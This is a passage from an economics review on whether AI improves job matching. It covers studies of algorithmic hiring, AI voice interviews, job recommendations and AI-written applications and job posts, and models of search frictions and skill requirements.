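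In the model of Murphy and colleagues, able people choose the work where they can apply their ability on the largest scale. A scientist who directs a thousand AI agents works on a much larger scale than one with three assistants, so AI could draw more talent into research. It could also increase the scale at which a trader works, or a lawyer who files lawsuits in bulk. If AI increases the scale of rent seeking more than that of invention and entrepreneurship, it would pull the most able people away from the work that raises growth.

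More ideas would also increase the demand for people who can turn them into products. EIG argues that even millions of AI geniuses might not bring a productivity boom if ideas still spread slowly between firms. In that case, finding a good founder or manager could become more valuable and finding another inventor less so.

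## Does AI match individual workers and employers better?

Gains from better matching depend on finding out who would do well where. AI systems now try to do this by helping employers choose among applicants, recommending vacancies to job-seekers, and predicting which of several employers would suit a person. Economists have studied each use with real applicants or their applications. AI helped a recruiter fill more posts and helped slightly more job-seekers into work, but few of the studies measured how much anyone produced afterwards.

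### Choosing whom to interview

Employers used software to choose staff long before language models existed. In 2018 Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li published a study of firms that had begun giving standardised tests to applicants for low-skill service jobs. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation, but the more often a manager did so, the sooner their hires tended to leave. If managers had overruled the test because they had useful information that it didn't capture, their hires should have stayed longer.

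A prediction from past hires is most reliable for applicants who resemble those hires. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studies this problem by comparing a Fortune 500 company's recruiters with two algorithms, using applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The standard algorithm picks the applicants it estimates the company would be most likely to hire after an interview. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it sometimes picks applicants about whom it has little data.

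Suppose the company has interviewed 400 graduates of one university and hired 80, a rate of 20 per cent with a margin of error of about 2 points. It has interviewed only 20 graduates of another and hired 3, a rate of 15 per cent with a margin of about 8 points. The standard algorithm picks the graduate of the first university because its hiring rate is higher. The exploring algorithm adds the margin of error to each rate, which gives 22 and 23 per cent, so it picks the graduate of the second. Whatever happens at the interview, its next estimate for the second university will be more accurate.

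The company hired 10 per cent of the applicants its recruiters chose to interview. Li and colleagues estimate that it would have hired 27 per cent of those picked by the exploring algorithm and 32 per cent of those picked by the standard one. At those rates, filling ten posts would take about 100 interviews if recruiters chose the applicants, 37 if the exploring algorithm did and 31 if the standard one did. The two algorithms also chose very different mixes of people, which affects who gains from such tools.

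Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on past applications and did not use them to choose whom to invite, so they knew the outcome only for people the company had interviewed. They dealt with this gap in several ways. In one, they assumed that applicants who weren't interviewed would have fared like interviewed applicants with similar résumés. In another, they used the company's random assignment of applications to lenient and strict screeners. Applicants who got past the strict screeners did no better afterwards than those who got past the lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters were not spotting talent that the data missed.

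The larger weakness is that an applicant counts as a good choice if the company hired them, so the algorithms learn to predict the company's decisions, including its mistakes. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for some hires. The algorithms' scores correlated more strongly with these records than did the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters, but the group was small and included none of the applicants the company had rejected.

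Language models can read a résumé more flexibly, but it is unclear whether they judge it better. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, review a comparison in which GPT-4 and human recruiters rated the same real résumés and agreed only to a limited extent. The comparison doesn't show whose ratings were right. Zhao and Wei also warn that predicting past clicks or applications more accurately doesn't prove that hiring has improved, because people can only apply for jobs they have seen.

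### Interviewing applicants

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest randomised test of AI in hiring, which took place in the Philippines between March and June 2025. Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff for large American and European firms. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month. Applicants had a structured interview of 10 to 20 minutes and then took written tests of English and analytical skill. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 13,557 applications to a human interviewer and 40,103 to an AI voice agent that used the same interview guide. A further 13,396 applicants could choose between the two. In every case a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the tests and decided whether to make an offer.

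| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, as a share of those who started | 82% | 82% |

The first three rows are shares of all applicants in each group. An AI interview raised offers by 12 per cent, job starts by 18 per cent and the number still employed after a month by 17 per cent. Only 15 per cent of the company's recruiters had predicted more offers after AI interviews, and only 13 per cent better retention.

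The last row shows that, among people who started work, those interviewed by AI were no more likely to stay, so the 17 per cent gain in retention comes from more people starting. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that candidates interviewed by AI were 6 per cent more likely to stay a month. That figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never turned up, although the article describes it as covering only those who started work.

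The AI may have led to more offers because it drew out better information, or because recruiters marked its interviews more generously. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten of the fourteen topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the human ones, and applicants whose interviews covered more topics were more likely to get offers. But recruiters also gave the AI's interviews higher scores, mainly by giving fewer of the lowest mark, although applicants interviewed by the AI did no better on the written tests and slightly worse in English. When the AI had done the interview, recruiters relied less on the interview score and more on the English test in deciding on offers. If recruiters had lowered their standards, the extra hires would probably have left sooner than the others, but they did not, at least in the first month.

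PSG's clients always needed staff, so recruiters made an offer to anyone above a certain standard, and a better interview could easily produce more hires. At an employer with ten vacancies and two hundred applicants, a better interview could change who got the jobs but not how many people did. Applicants in the Philippines often apply to several recruiters at once, so some of the extra hires would probably have found similar work through a competitor. An 18 per cent rise in job starts at one company could therefore mean a much smaller rise in employment.

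AI interviews did not make hiring faster. Among successful applicants interviewed remotely, the AI made contact sooner, but recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide, compared with 2.6 days when they had done the interview themselves. The whole process took 22 days instead of 19. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, while a human one costs about $2.48 in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one. Whether AI saves money in the Philippines therefore depends on what the supplier charges.

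About 5 per cent of applicants in the AI group ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and technical faults disrupted 7 per cent of the interviews. Given a choice, 78 per cent of applicants picked the AI, and they scored slightly lower on both tests than those who picked a person. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, which describes later work with the same recruiter, offering the choice helps firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones.

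After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which had supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. He thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best, and the evidence covers only those jobs. Companies already use it for other work. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes Zara, an AI interviewer that micro1 uses to recruit professionals for remote work. Zara held roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, and the volume nearly doubled between March and September 2026.

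An interview can also reveal skills that a résumé hides. *Better Together* (2025) cites surveys in which 78 per cent of job-seekers had considered overstating their skills and 60 per cent had claimed in-demand skills they lacked. In its experiments, some recruiters received a report from an AI-led interview along with each candidate's résumé. They picked people with weaker résumés but, by the AI's assessment, stronger skills. The reports clearly changed their choices, but the evidence that they chose better workers is weaker because an AI also judged the skills. Only about a quarter of the people invited completed the interview, which takes 30 to 40 minutes. An employer that requires one may lose good applicants who have other offers.

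### Recommending jobs to people

A matching tool can also help people find employers they would not have considered. Sweden's public employment service runs Platsbanken, a free job board that carries almost every vacancy posted in the country. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot built a recommendation system for the site and tested it from April 2021 to March 2022. *How can AI improve search and matching?* (2023) reports their preliminary results.

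The system used only records of which job ads each visitor had clicked on, because data protection law ruled out using work histories in everyday operation. It gave each visitor and each vacancy a list of 128 numbers, and scored a pairing by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It adjusted the numbers until pairings in which the visitor had clicked on the ad got high scores. A visitor who had clicked on the same warehouse ads as a group of other people would then get a high score for a bakery ad that the others had clicked on and this visitor had never seen.

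Le Barbanchon and colleagues randomised both sides of the market, covering 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. Some visitors saw recommendations and others saw the ordinary site, and only a random subset of vacancies could be recommended. They also left some local markets out of the trial. If they had randomised only the job-seekers, they could not have told whether the recommendations created new matches or just helped one applicant beat another.

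Visitors who saw recommendations clicked on the recommended ads 44 per cent more and on other ads 1 per cent less. In the six months after they first saw a recommendation, their employment was 0.7 per cent higher. If 600 of every 1,000 visitors would have had a job anyway, about four more would be in work.

Showing someone a vacancy raised the chance that they later worked at that workplace by 10 per cent, but much of this came from people taking one suitable job instead of another. Across all the vacancies that the system picked for a person, including those that the trial kept off the list, employment at those workplaces rose by only 2 per cent. Le Barbanchon and colleagues calculate that job-seekers applied to these vacancies 9 per cent more often, which would have raised employment there by 3.1 per cent if the extra applications had been as likely to succeed as the others. Their lower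 success rate reduced the gain by about 1 percentage point, and stiffer competition for the recommended jobs reduced it by only about 0.05 points.

The effects were about twice as large for people who were young, were unemployed or had little education. They were also larger for less popular vacancies and for jobs farther from a person's home or usual occupation. One would expect this pattern if people were missing good jobs because they had not thought to look for them.

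Employers gained less than job-seekers. Vacancies that could appear as recommendations received 2 per cent more applications, but firms with more of these vacancies did not hire significantly more people. The firms may have filled the same posts with different people. Comparisons with the local markets left out of the trial did not show much displacement, but the result could differ in a market where every job-seeker applies with an AI assistant.

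In other trials, job-seekers received suggestions of occupations rather than particular vacancies. Le Barbanchon and colleagues describe two by Michèle Belot and co-authors. In the first, the suggestions led to more interviews for job-seekers who had been searching narrowly. In the second, they also helped people who had been out of work for a long time. However, Steffen Altmann and co-authors found signs that such suggestions can help some job-seekers at the expense of others.

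The Swedish system predates the current language models and had no information about what its users could do. A system that reads résumés and job ads might recommend much better jobs, so the effect could be larger than 0.7 per cent. It might also do no better, if most job-seekers already know which jobs they could get and are held back mainly by a shortage of vacancies.

### Predicting which employer suits whom

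The two kinds of tool described so far work from one side of the market. An employer's model can rank that employer's applicants, but it can't predict whether a rejected applicant would do well at another firm. Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, had data that could address this, from a hiring platform in Mexico on which applicants to different employers answer the same 42 questions about traits such as emotional control, honesty and willingness to help colleagues.

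Three large employers took part: a consumer goods company hiring warehouse and delivery workers, a chain of coffee shops and a chain of clothing shops. For each, Alidaee and colleagues trained a model to predict from the answers whether a new worker would still be there after 90 days. They knew the outcomes of 8,119 past hires. They then used all three models on 172,242 later applications to predict each applicant's chance of staying at each firm.

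Each model worked well for its own firm. Given one worker who stayed and one who left, it gave the stayer the higher score 86 to 91 per cent of the time. For workers at another firm, it did so 47 to 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. At the clothing chain, for example, workers who scored higher for emotional control tended to stay, while at the coffee chain they tended to leave.

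These results are evidence against the assumption, common in models of sorting, that every employer would agree on who the best worker is. They fit the finding in *Human Capital in Context* that the quality of a match depends partly on the particular pairing. But the three firms hire for different kinds of job. A warehouse worker and a barista need different traits, so some of the apparent difference between firms may be a difference between occupations.

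For each application, Alidaee and colleagues compared the predicted chance of staying at the firm where the person had applied with the highest of the three firms' predictions. The gap averaged 21.8 percentage points. It was 16.4 points among the fifth of applicants with the lowest overall test scores and 26.9 points among the fifth with the highest.

Part of this gap arises because some firms keep workers longer regardless of fit. The coffee chain kept 66 per cent of its new workers for 90 days and the consumer goods company only 36 per cent, so nearly anyone would look more likely to stay at the coffee chain. To remove this effect, Alidaee and colleagues adjusted the three models to make their average predictions equal, while keeping each model's ranking of applicants. The average gap fell by about 30 per cent, to 15.1 points. It was 14.2 points for the lowest-scoring fifth and 19.9 for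 the highest.

Even 15.1 points is probably an overestimate, because the calculation picks the highest of three uncertain predictions. Suppose a worker has a 50 per cent chance of staying at any of the three firms, but each firm's model is equally likely to predict 40 or 60. The highest of the three will be 60 seven times out of eight, so it will average 57.5. Redirecting the worker then appears to raise retention by 7.5 points, when the true gain is zero.

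The Mexican models have sizable errors. When Alidaee and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of the same firm's data, the two rankings of applicants had a correlation of only 0.38 to 0.45. Models trained on all the data would be more stable. The differences between firms do seem to be more than chance, since rankings from different firms' models were slightly negatively correlated, which did not happen in any of 500 trials with the firms' names shuffled. But the shuffling test covers only rankings, so it doesn't show how much of the 15.1 points is real.

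The gains are predictions about moves that nobody made, and Alidaee and colleagues say that only an experiment could show whether redirecting applicants would make them stay longer. The calculation also doesn't limit the number of jobs at each firm, so it could assign most applicants to the coffee chain even if the chain could not hire most of them. It ignores pay, location and preferences too, so some people might refuse their assigned job.

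### From staying longer to producing more

Employers like to measure retention because it is easy to record and replacing people is expensive. The output gained from higher retention depends on how much output is lost when workers are replaced. Suppose a call centre has 100 desks and each new worker spends the first month in training, producing nothing. If people stay five months on average, four-fifths of the desks are productive at any time, and if they stay six months, five-sixths are. Staying 20 per cent longer therefore raises output by about 4 per cent. In a job that takes a day to learn, the same improvement in retention would add almost nothing.

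A firm can also raise retention without gaining better workers. People with few other options tend to stay, so an algorithm trained to predict who will leave may learn to reject applicants whom other employers would want. When someone leaves for a job that suits them better, the country gains even though the old employer loses, so a tool that kept everyone in their first job could lower output. In the Philippine trial, 59 per cent of those who left did so by choice, and a new job was one of the main reasons.

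Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, report no decline in the productivity of workers hired after AI interviews. Zhao and Wei point out that only some hires had performance records and that the three performance measures covered different sets of workers. Within those groups there were no significant differences. If this holds for all hires, AI helped the recruiter's clients fill more posts with equally productive people, but it did not find them more productive people, which is what a better match would mean in models of sorting.

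Other trials have found larger effects on performance. In a 2020 working paper that Jabarian and Henkel cite, Bo Cowgill studied a company that let an algorithm overrule its recruiters at the résumé stage. The candidates the algorithm chose were more likely to accept an offer and more productive once hired. The study covered one employer hiring skilled staff, and one employer's gain can be another's loss if both wanted the same person.

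Employment is more closely tied to output, because someone who moves from unemployment into a job adds what they produce there. Suppose that a fifth of a country's workforce used a system like the Swedish one, that employment among them rose by 0.7 per cent, that nobody else lost a job as a result and that the newly employed were as productive as the average worker. Output would then rise by about 0.14 per cent (0.2 × 0.7). This is a tenth of the 1.4 per cent that Bagger and Lentz estimate a planner could gain in Denmark at current search costs. It leaves out any gain from people who would have had a job anyway but found a better one, which the Swedish employment figures do not measure.

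To measure the reallocation gain directly, an experiment would take people whom an algorithm wants to redirect, send a random half to the recommended employer and leave the rest where they had applied. It would record what both groups produced and what happened to the people who would otherwise have held those jobs. The refugee trial by Bansak and colleagues came closest in design, since it compared algorithmic matching with the usual process, but it measured employment. Output would be harder to record because both employers would have to measure it the same way, and employers as different as a coffee shop and a warehouse have little reason to do so.

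## What happens when everyone can search, apply and hire more cheaply?

A trial that gives a new tool to some job-seekers compares them with people who don't have it, so it doesn't show what would happen if everyone had it. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly half a million job-seekers in an online labour market. Employers were 8 per cent more likely to hire people who had received software help with writing their résumés.

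Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs and half of them have such a tool. If employers still fill 100 jobs but are 8 per cent more likely to pick a user, 10.4 per cent of users find work and 9.6 per cent of the others do. The users gain only because the others lose, which economists call displacement. Once everyone has the tool, each person's chance returns to 10 per cent. Output rises only if the tool helps employers choose better or fill jobs that would have stayed empty.

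Displacement isn't always this complete. In the Swedish trial of job recommendations, increased competition for the recommended jobs offset very little of the gain in employment. But that tool changed which vacancies people noticed, not how much effort it took to apply. When applying takes almost no effort, employers may receive more applications than they can read, and a good application may no longer indicate a good applicant.

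### Why easier job search didn't shorten unemployment

Online job search is the closest precedent. The share of unemployed Americans who used the internet to look for work rose from about 40 per cent in 1998 to over 70 per cent by the mid-2010s. In 1979–80, about 70 per cent of unemployed people who applied for any job in a given month sent three applications or fewer. By 2021–22, almost 20 per cent sent more than 20.

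Bagga and Mann (2026), in *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring*, ask why hiring nevertheless became slower. Unemployed Americans had been looking for work for an average of about 3 months in the late 1990s and 5.1 months in the late 2010s, when the unemployment rate was about as low. Employers filled a typical vacancy within two to three weeks in the 1970s and 1980s, and now take more than a month.

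Bagga and Mann summarise the change with a measure called matching efficiency:

matching efficiency = unemployed people hired ÷ √(vacancies × unemployed people)

Matching efficiency is the number of unemployed people hired in a month divided by the square root of vacancies times job seekers. If employers hire 2 million unemployed people in a month with 4 million vacancies and 9 million people looking, it is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Matching efficiency fell by a quarter between the late 1990s and the late 2010s. It is now 0.5 log points lower than in 1975, a fall of about 40 per cent (e^−0.5 = 0.61), though Bagga and Mann describe it as a halving. An older and better-educated workforce doesn't explain why unemployment lasts longer, and unemployment benefits did not become steadily more generous over the period.

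Their explanation is that employers became more selective when applying became easier. In their model, 19 per cent of workers are of a weaker type, and an employer can't tell which type an applicant is without paying for a check. The employer has already paid to create the vacancy and loses only time by waiting. When few people apply, it makes sense to hire some applicants unchecked, because the next one may take a long time to arrive. When many apply, the employer can reject anyone who hasn't passed a check. Weaker workers then stay unemployed for longer and keep applying, which lowers the average quality of applicants and gives employers another reason to be careful.

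The table shows the model's results when applying becomes easy enough for applications to rise as much as they actually did. Applications per job found is the product of the other two figures for each group.

| | Late 1990s | Late 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker workers: applications a month | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| Weaker workers: months unemployed | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Weaker workers: applications per job found | 22 | 70 |
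| Stronger workers: applications a month | 9.2 | 19.3 |
| Stronger workers: months unemployed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stronger workers: applications per job found | 10 | 20 |

Stronger and weaker workers both send twice as many applications, but stronger workers find jobs only as quickly as before and weaker workers wait three months longer. Average unemployment lasts 73 per cent longer in the model and 71 per cent longer in the data. Matching efficiency falls by 21 per cent in the model and 25 per cent in the data. Bagga and Mann did not choose the cost of applying to produce these results, so the close fit is evidence for the model.

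The average wait rises a lot because the delays fall on a few people. If every unemployed person has a 50 per cent chance of finding a job each month, the average wait is two months. If half of them have a 90 per cent chance and the other half have a 10 per cent chance, the average chance is still 50 per cent, but the average wait is 5.6 months.

Other evidence fits the explanation without proving it. Recruitment and other human resources specialists made up 4 per cent of American business and financial staff in 1998 and nearly 9 per cent in 2024. Industries that advertise more of their jobs online had larger falls in matching efficiency and hired more recruiters, though these industries may differ in other ways.

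The model's results are discouraging for reallocation. Average worker welfare falls by 0.1 per cent, while weaker workers lose 5.2 per cent and stronger ones see no change. The average loss is small partly because of the extreme assumption that a stronger worker produces 9.4 times as much as a weaker one, so losses among the weaker hardly affect the total. The model also rules out most of the benefit one might expect from easier search, because it assumes that a worker who is good at one firm is equally good at all of them.

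### How pickier hiring can raise output

Martellini and Menzio (2020), in *Declining Search Frictions, Unemployment, and Growth*, allow for that benefit. They start from a similar puzzle, that American unemployment has had no overall trend in 90 years even though telephones, cars and the internet must have made it easier for workers and employers to find each other. They also conclude that people became pickier, but about fit rather than general ability. When a worker and an employer meet, they see how productive the pairing would be and decide whether to go ahead. If both expect to meet more alternatives soon, they hold out for a better match.

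The two effects can cancel exactly. Suppose the chance that a pairing has a quality of at least R is R^−α, where the lowest possible quality is 1. This is a Pareto distribution, and a smaller α means that excellent matches are more common. If α is 5 and meetings become twice as frequent, workers and employers can raise their minimum standard by 15 per cent (2^(1/5) = 1.15). Half as many meetings then lead to a job, so people find work at the same pace as before, but the average match is 15 per cent more productive. If α is 10, the gain is 7 per cent. In general,

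annual productivity growth from easier search = annual growth in meetings ÷ α

Martellini and Menzio used applications per vacancy to estimate how fast meetings had increased. American employers averaged 24 applications per vacancy in the early 1980s. In 2011, one job site averaged 31 and another 59, which implies growth of about 2.2 per cent a year. Easier search would then have added 0.44 percentage points a year to productivity growth if α is 5, or 0.22 points if it is 10. The higher figure is more than the 0.3 points that Jones credited to all improvements in allocation together.

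Martellini and Menzio point out that applications are an imperfect measure of meetings. If people apply only for jobs they already know suit them, the count understates how much easier search has become. If easier applying leads people to send applications that have little chance, the count overstates it. With AI, overstatement is the larger problem. Bagga and Mann cite a report from the recruiting company Greenhouse that applications per posting have roughly doubled since ChatGPT's release. If all of these were real meetings, the formula would eventually give a gain in output per worker of 7 to 15 per cent. American labour productivity is only about 2 per cent above its pre-pandemic forecast, and AI's effect on hiring is at most one of several reasons for that.

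The lasting effect on growth is also in dispute. Córdoba, Isojärvi and Li (2025), in *Declining Search Frictions, Unemployment, and Growth Revisited*, show that it depends on match quality following a Pareto distribution. With an exponential distribution, in which excellent matches are rarer, unemployment can also stay constant as search gets easier, but each doubling of meetings raises the standard for accepting a match by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. If the first doubling raises it from 1 to 1.14, or 14 per cent, the tenth raises it from 2.25 to 2.39, or only 6 per cent. Economists can't observe the quality of matches that nobody made, so it is hard to know which distribution is right. The choice matters little for one or two doublings, but a great deal for any claim that better search could raise growth permanently.

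Cheaper search probably improves fit in some occupations and mainly sorts people by ability in others. Martellini and Menzio (2020) argue in *Jacks of All Trades and Masters of One* that easier search does little for people who would be about equally productive in many jobs, and much more for specialists whose productivity depends on finding the right one. They find that wages vary less and have grown more slowly in routine occupations, as they would expect, although automation could also explain the slower growth.

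The most direct evidence on online search comes from Norway, where broadband reached different areas at different times. Manudeep Bhuller, Andreas Kostøl and Trond Vigtel, whose work Martellini and Menzio cite, found that 13 per cent fewer firms reported trouble recruiting once broadband arrived. Vacancies closed 7 per cent sooner, whereas Bagga and Mann's mechanism would have made them last longer. Unemployed people who found jobs earned 3 per cent more, which suggests better matches, or at least better-paid ones. But employers may have received far fewer online applications in those years than they did later, so the Norwegian result doesn't show what happens once an application takes seconds.

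### What AI does to the flood

Generative AI has cut the time needed to write a job application to almost nothing. Cui, Dias and Ye cite a report that applications on LinkedIn rose by 45 per cent in a year. Bagga and Mann used their model to estimate the effect of AI, assuming that it makes applying easier and also makes applications less informative about the applicant.

If applying became easier and nothing else changed, average unemployment would last 32 per cent longer. Less informative applications partly offset this because they make checks less accurate, so employers gain less from checking and hire more people unchecked. With both changes, unemployment lasts 15 per cent longer than in 2019 and the job-finding rate falls by 6 per cent. Welfare falls by 1.4 per cent for weaker workers but barely changes on average.

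In the data up to 2025, unemployment lasted 5 per cent longer than before the pandemic and the job-finding rate was 12 per cent lower. The model therefore overstates the rise in unemployment duration and understates the fall in the job-finding rate. Many other things affected hiring in those years, so the comparison is a weak test of whether AI was responsible. Bagga and Mann also left out AI's effect on the cost of checking applicants, for which they found no reliable estimates. In their model, cheaper checks would lengthen unemployment further.

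### Applications that no longer reveal ability

An application can reveal ability even if nothing in it is useful to the employer. The economist Michael Spence explained this in 1973. Suppose a good programmer understands a job advertisement at once and can write a tailored proposal in 5 minutes, while a poor one needs 30. If the better chance of getting the job is worth 10 minutes' work, only the good programmer will write one, so the employer can safely prefer people who do. When a language model writes the proposal for both of them in seconds, the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

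In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off digital tasks. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. Each application includes a price and a short written proposal. They had a language model score the proposals on questions such as whether the writer had clearly read the advertisement.

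Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut. By 2024, it helped only as much as a cut of about $15. Workers who wrote better-tailored proposals had once been more likely to complete the job successfully, but that link disappeared. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took workers longer were less tailored. Meanwhile, average applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and employers filled a slightly smaller share of their jobs. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business that employers on the site get about 60 applications within minutes.

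AI also changed what programmers could do and what employers wanted, so these figures don't show who lost work because of the lost signal. To isolate that effect, Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT and then simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Ratings and other visible information account for only 3 per cent of the estimated differences in ability in this market. Employers therefore rely more on price, which counts against able workers because they tend to ask for more.

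In the simulation, total surplus, the value of the work to employers minus its cost to workers, falls by only 1 per cent. Much of the loss is offset because less able workers also have lower costs and nobody spends time on proposals any more. Wages fall by 5 per cent. Average winning bids on the site fell by about that much, from $113 to $108, but so did bids in general, so this is a weak test of the simulation. The simulation is also an extreme case, since proposals were still worth something to employers in 2024. A hospital hiring a nurse loses much less when her letter stops being informative, because it can check her licence and references.

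In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then asked employers and investors to judge how expert the writers were. The researchers compared these judgements with each writer's real experience and found that access to ChatGPT increased mistakes by 4 to 9 per cent.

Whether AI makes experts and novices easier or harder to tell apart depends on whom it helps more. Suppose an expert's pitch scores 8 and a novice's scores 5. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's score and 3 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1. If it adds 2 points for the expert and nothing for the novice, the gap grows to 5. Cowgill and colleagues found that AI helped novices slightly more on average. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, it helped experts more, and evaluators judged these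 writers more accurately. A good engineer with poor English may have had the knowledge but no way to show it. Helping such people show what they know could be a real gain from reallocation, and it may help explain why Wiles and colleagues found no sign that writing help had deprived employers of a useful signal.

### Job posts from employers who aren't hiring

AI can also lead employers to post more jobs. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, ran an experiment in mid-2023 with newly registered employers who were about to post their first job in an online labour market. Some were offered an AI tool that would write a first draft of the post from a sentence or two about the job, and about three-quarters of them accepted. Employers with the tool spent 44 per cent less time writing and were 19 per cent more likely to post a job.

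Employers posted 19 per cent more jobs when AI helped write the posts, but they did not hire more people. According to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, posts written with AI were 15 per cent less likely to lead to a hire, which is enough to cancel the increase (1.19 × 0.85 = 1.01). Many of the extra posts came from employers who only wanted to see who was available. The AI's drafts were also more generic, asking for software experience where an employer might have named the programming language and the years of practice required.

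Writing a job post by hand took effort, which probably screened out many employers who weren't serious about hiring. An earlier draft of the study, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), reported that normally only a quarter of employers who started a first post finished it. Job-seekers could also take a long, detailed post as a sign that the employer meant to hire. With AI drafts, all posts were about the same length, and those that employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants than the others. The earlier draft counted over 100,000 additional applications to employers who had the AI drafting tool. Wiles and Horton put job-seekers' losses per post at six times the value of the time employers saved.

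The experiment used an early language model and employers new to the site. A better tool might ask about missing details before writing the post, but it would still make it easier to post a job without intending to fill it.

### Tests, interviews, fees and agents

Employers who can't trust written applications can look for evidence that is harder to fake. In the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators' demand for costlier evidence, such as background checks, rose by about 6 to 9 per cent when applicants could use ChatGPT. Applicants could also take one verified skill test and send the result to many employers, but the test would have to be supervised because AI can now answer many tests well.

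Employers can also check applicants with AI interviews. The Philippine recruiter's interviews cost about $1.30 to $3.03 each and led to more hires, but that trial covered only one company. If every employer interviewed every applicant, the interviews for an average coding job on Freelancer.com, with 63 applicants, would cost $82 to $191, while the winning bid averages $108. They would also take 10 to 21 hours of the applicants' combined time, and all but one applicant would get nothing for it. For a permanent job, the employer's cost would be trivial, so employers would be more likely to impose those hours on applicants.

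Bagga and Mann prove that in their model cheaper or more accurate checks on applicants can make employers more selective and leave weaker workers waiting longer for a job, just as cheaper applications can. Where fit matters more than general ability, the same checks could direct people to jobs that suit them and raise output. The gain therefore depends on whether the checks identify the best workers overall or the best worker for each particular job.

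Limits on applications, or small charges for them, would restore some of the application costs that technology removed. In Bagga and Mann's model, returning to the application costs of the late 1990s would raise weaker workers' welfare by about 5 per cent without making stronger workers worse off. In Martellini and Menzio's model, anything that reduces meetings between workers and employers leads people to settle for worse matches, so output falls. A cap that stops someone from sending a hundred careless applications is probably worthwhile under either model, but a tight one could stop an unusual candidate from trying an unlikely employer, and charges are harder on people who are short of money.

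Wiles has proposed charging employers 10 cents or a dollar each time they use AI to write a job post, to deter those who don't intend to hire. She and Horton did not test this. The form of the charge would matter. Freelancer.com offers its AI writing tool to workers who pay for a monthly subscription, so each additional application costs them nothing extra.

AI agents could go further and act for both sides. A worker's agent could examine every vacancy and ask employers' agents about pay, hours and duties, and people would read only the few cases that looked promising. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect such agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but also to create congestion. If an agent costs nothing to run, a worker has no reason to stop at ten applications, and if everyone's agent applies everywhere, employers'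 agents will be flooded with applications, as recruiters are now.

Shahidi and colleagues also argue that agents make new kinds of market possible, because they can find out people's preferences and verify identities cheaply. American hospitals already fill training posts for new doctors through a central system in which applicants and hospitals rank each other and an algorithm matches them. Sending more applications doesn't move anyone up a hospital's list. Few people could rank a thousand ordinary vacancies by hand, but an agent that knew a person well could do it for them. Such a system would still depend on honest information about applicants' skills, which agents might exaggerate just as applicants do.

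Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare to future evidence. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports an early result from a field experiment with 4,562 job-seekers. Those told that AI would do the matching were about a quarter less likely to take part than those told that humans would do it or told nothing about the method. The experiment did not measure the quality of the matches, and people may become more comfortable with AI matching as it spreads. But if the people who stay away are those with the best alternatives, employers would be choosing from a weaker group of applicants, however good the matching was.

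## Could AI open jobs to people who now lack the skills for them?

Better matching takes the skills each job requires as given, but AI can also change which skills a job requires. If software drafts contracts well enough that a paralegal only has to check them, a law firm can give her work that used to need a lawyer, though she knows no more law than before. The extra output comes partly from reallocation and partly from new technology.

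### How AI changes what a job requires

Althoff and Reichardt built their model to estimate how much such changes matter in the United States. In the model, each worker has manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills. Each of the 93 occupations is a bundle of tasks that require these skills at levels from 1 to 7. Workers choose an occupation every year, weighing the pay against what the job would teach them.

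A worker's productivity at a task depends on her general skill and on how far she falls short of what the task needs:

productivity = general skill × e^(−0.044 × d²)

where d is the shortfall in points. If she falls short in several skills, the squared shortfalls add up. Althoff and Reichardt estimated the 0.044 from the careers of Americans whom a national survey has followed since 1979. The table shows what happens when AI lowers a requirement by one point, which is the most common change they expect.

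| Shortfall before AI | Productivity before, compared with a task within reach | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% | none |
| 1 point | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 2 points | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 3 points | 67% | 84% | 25% |

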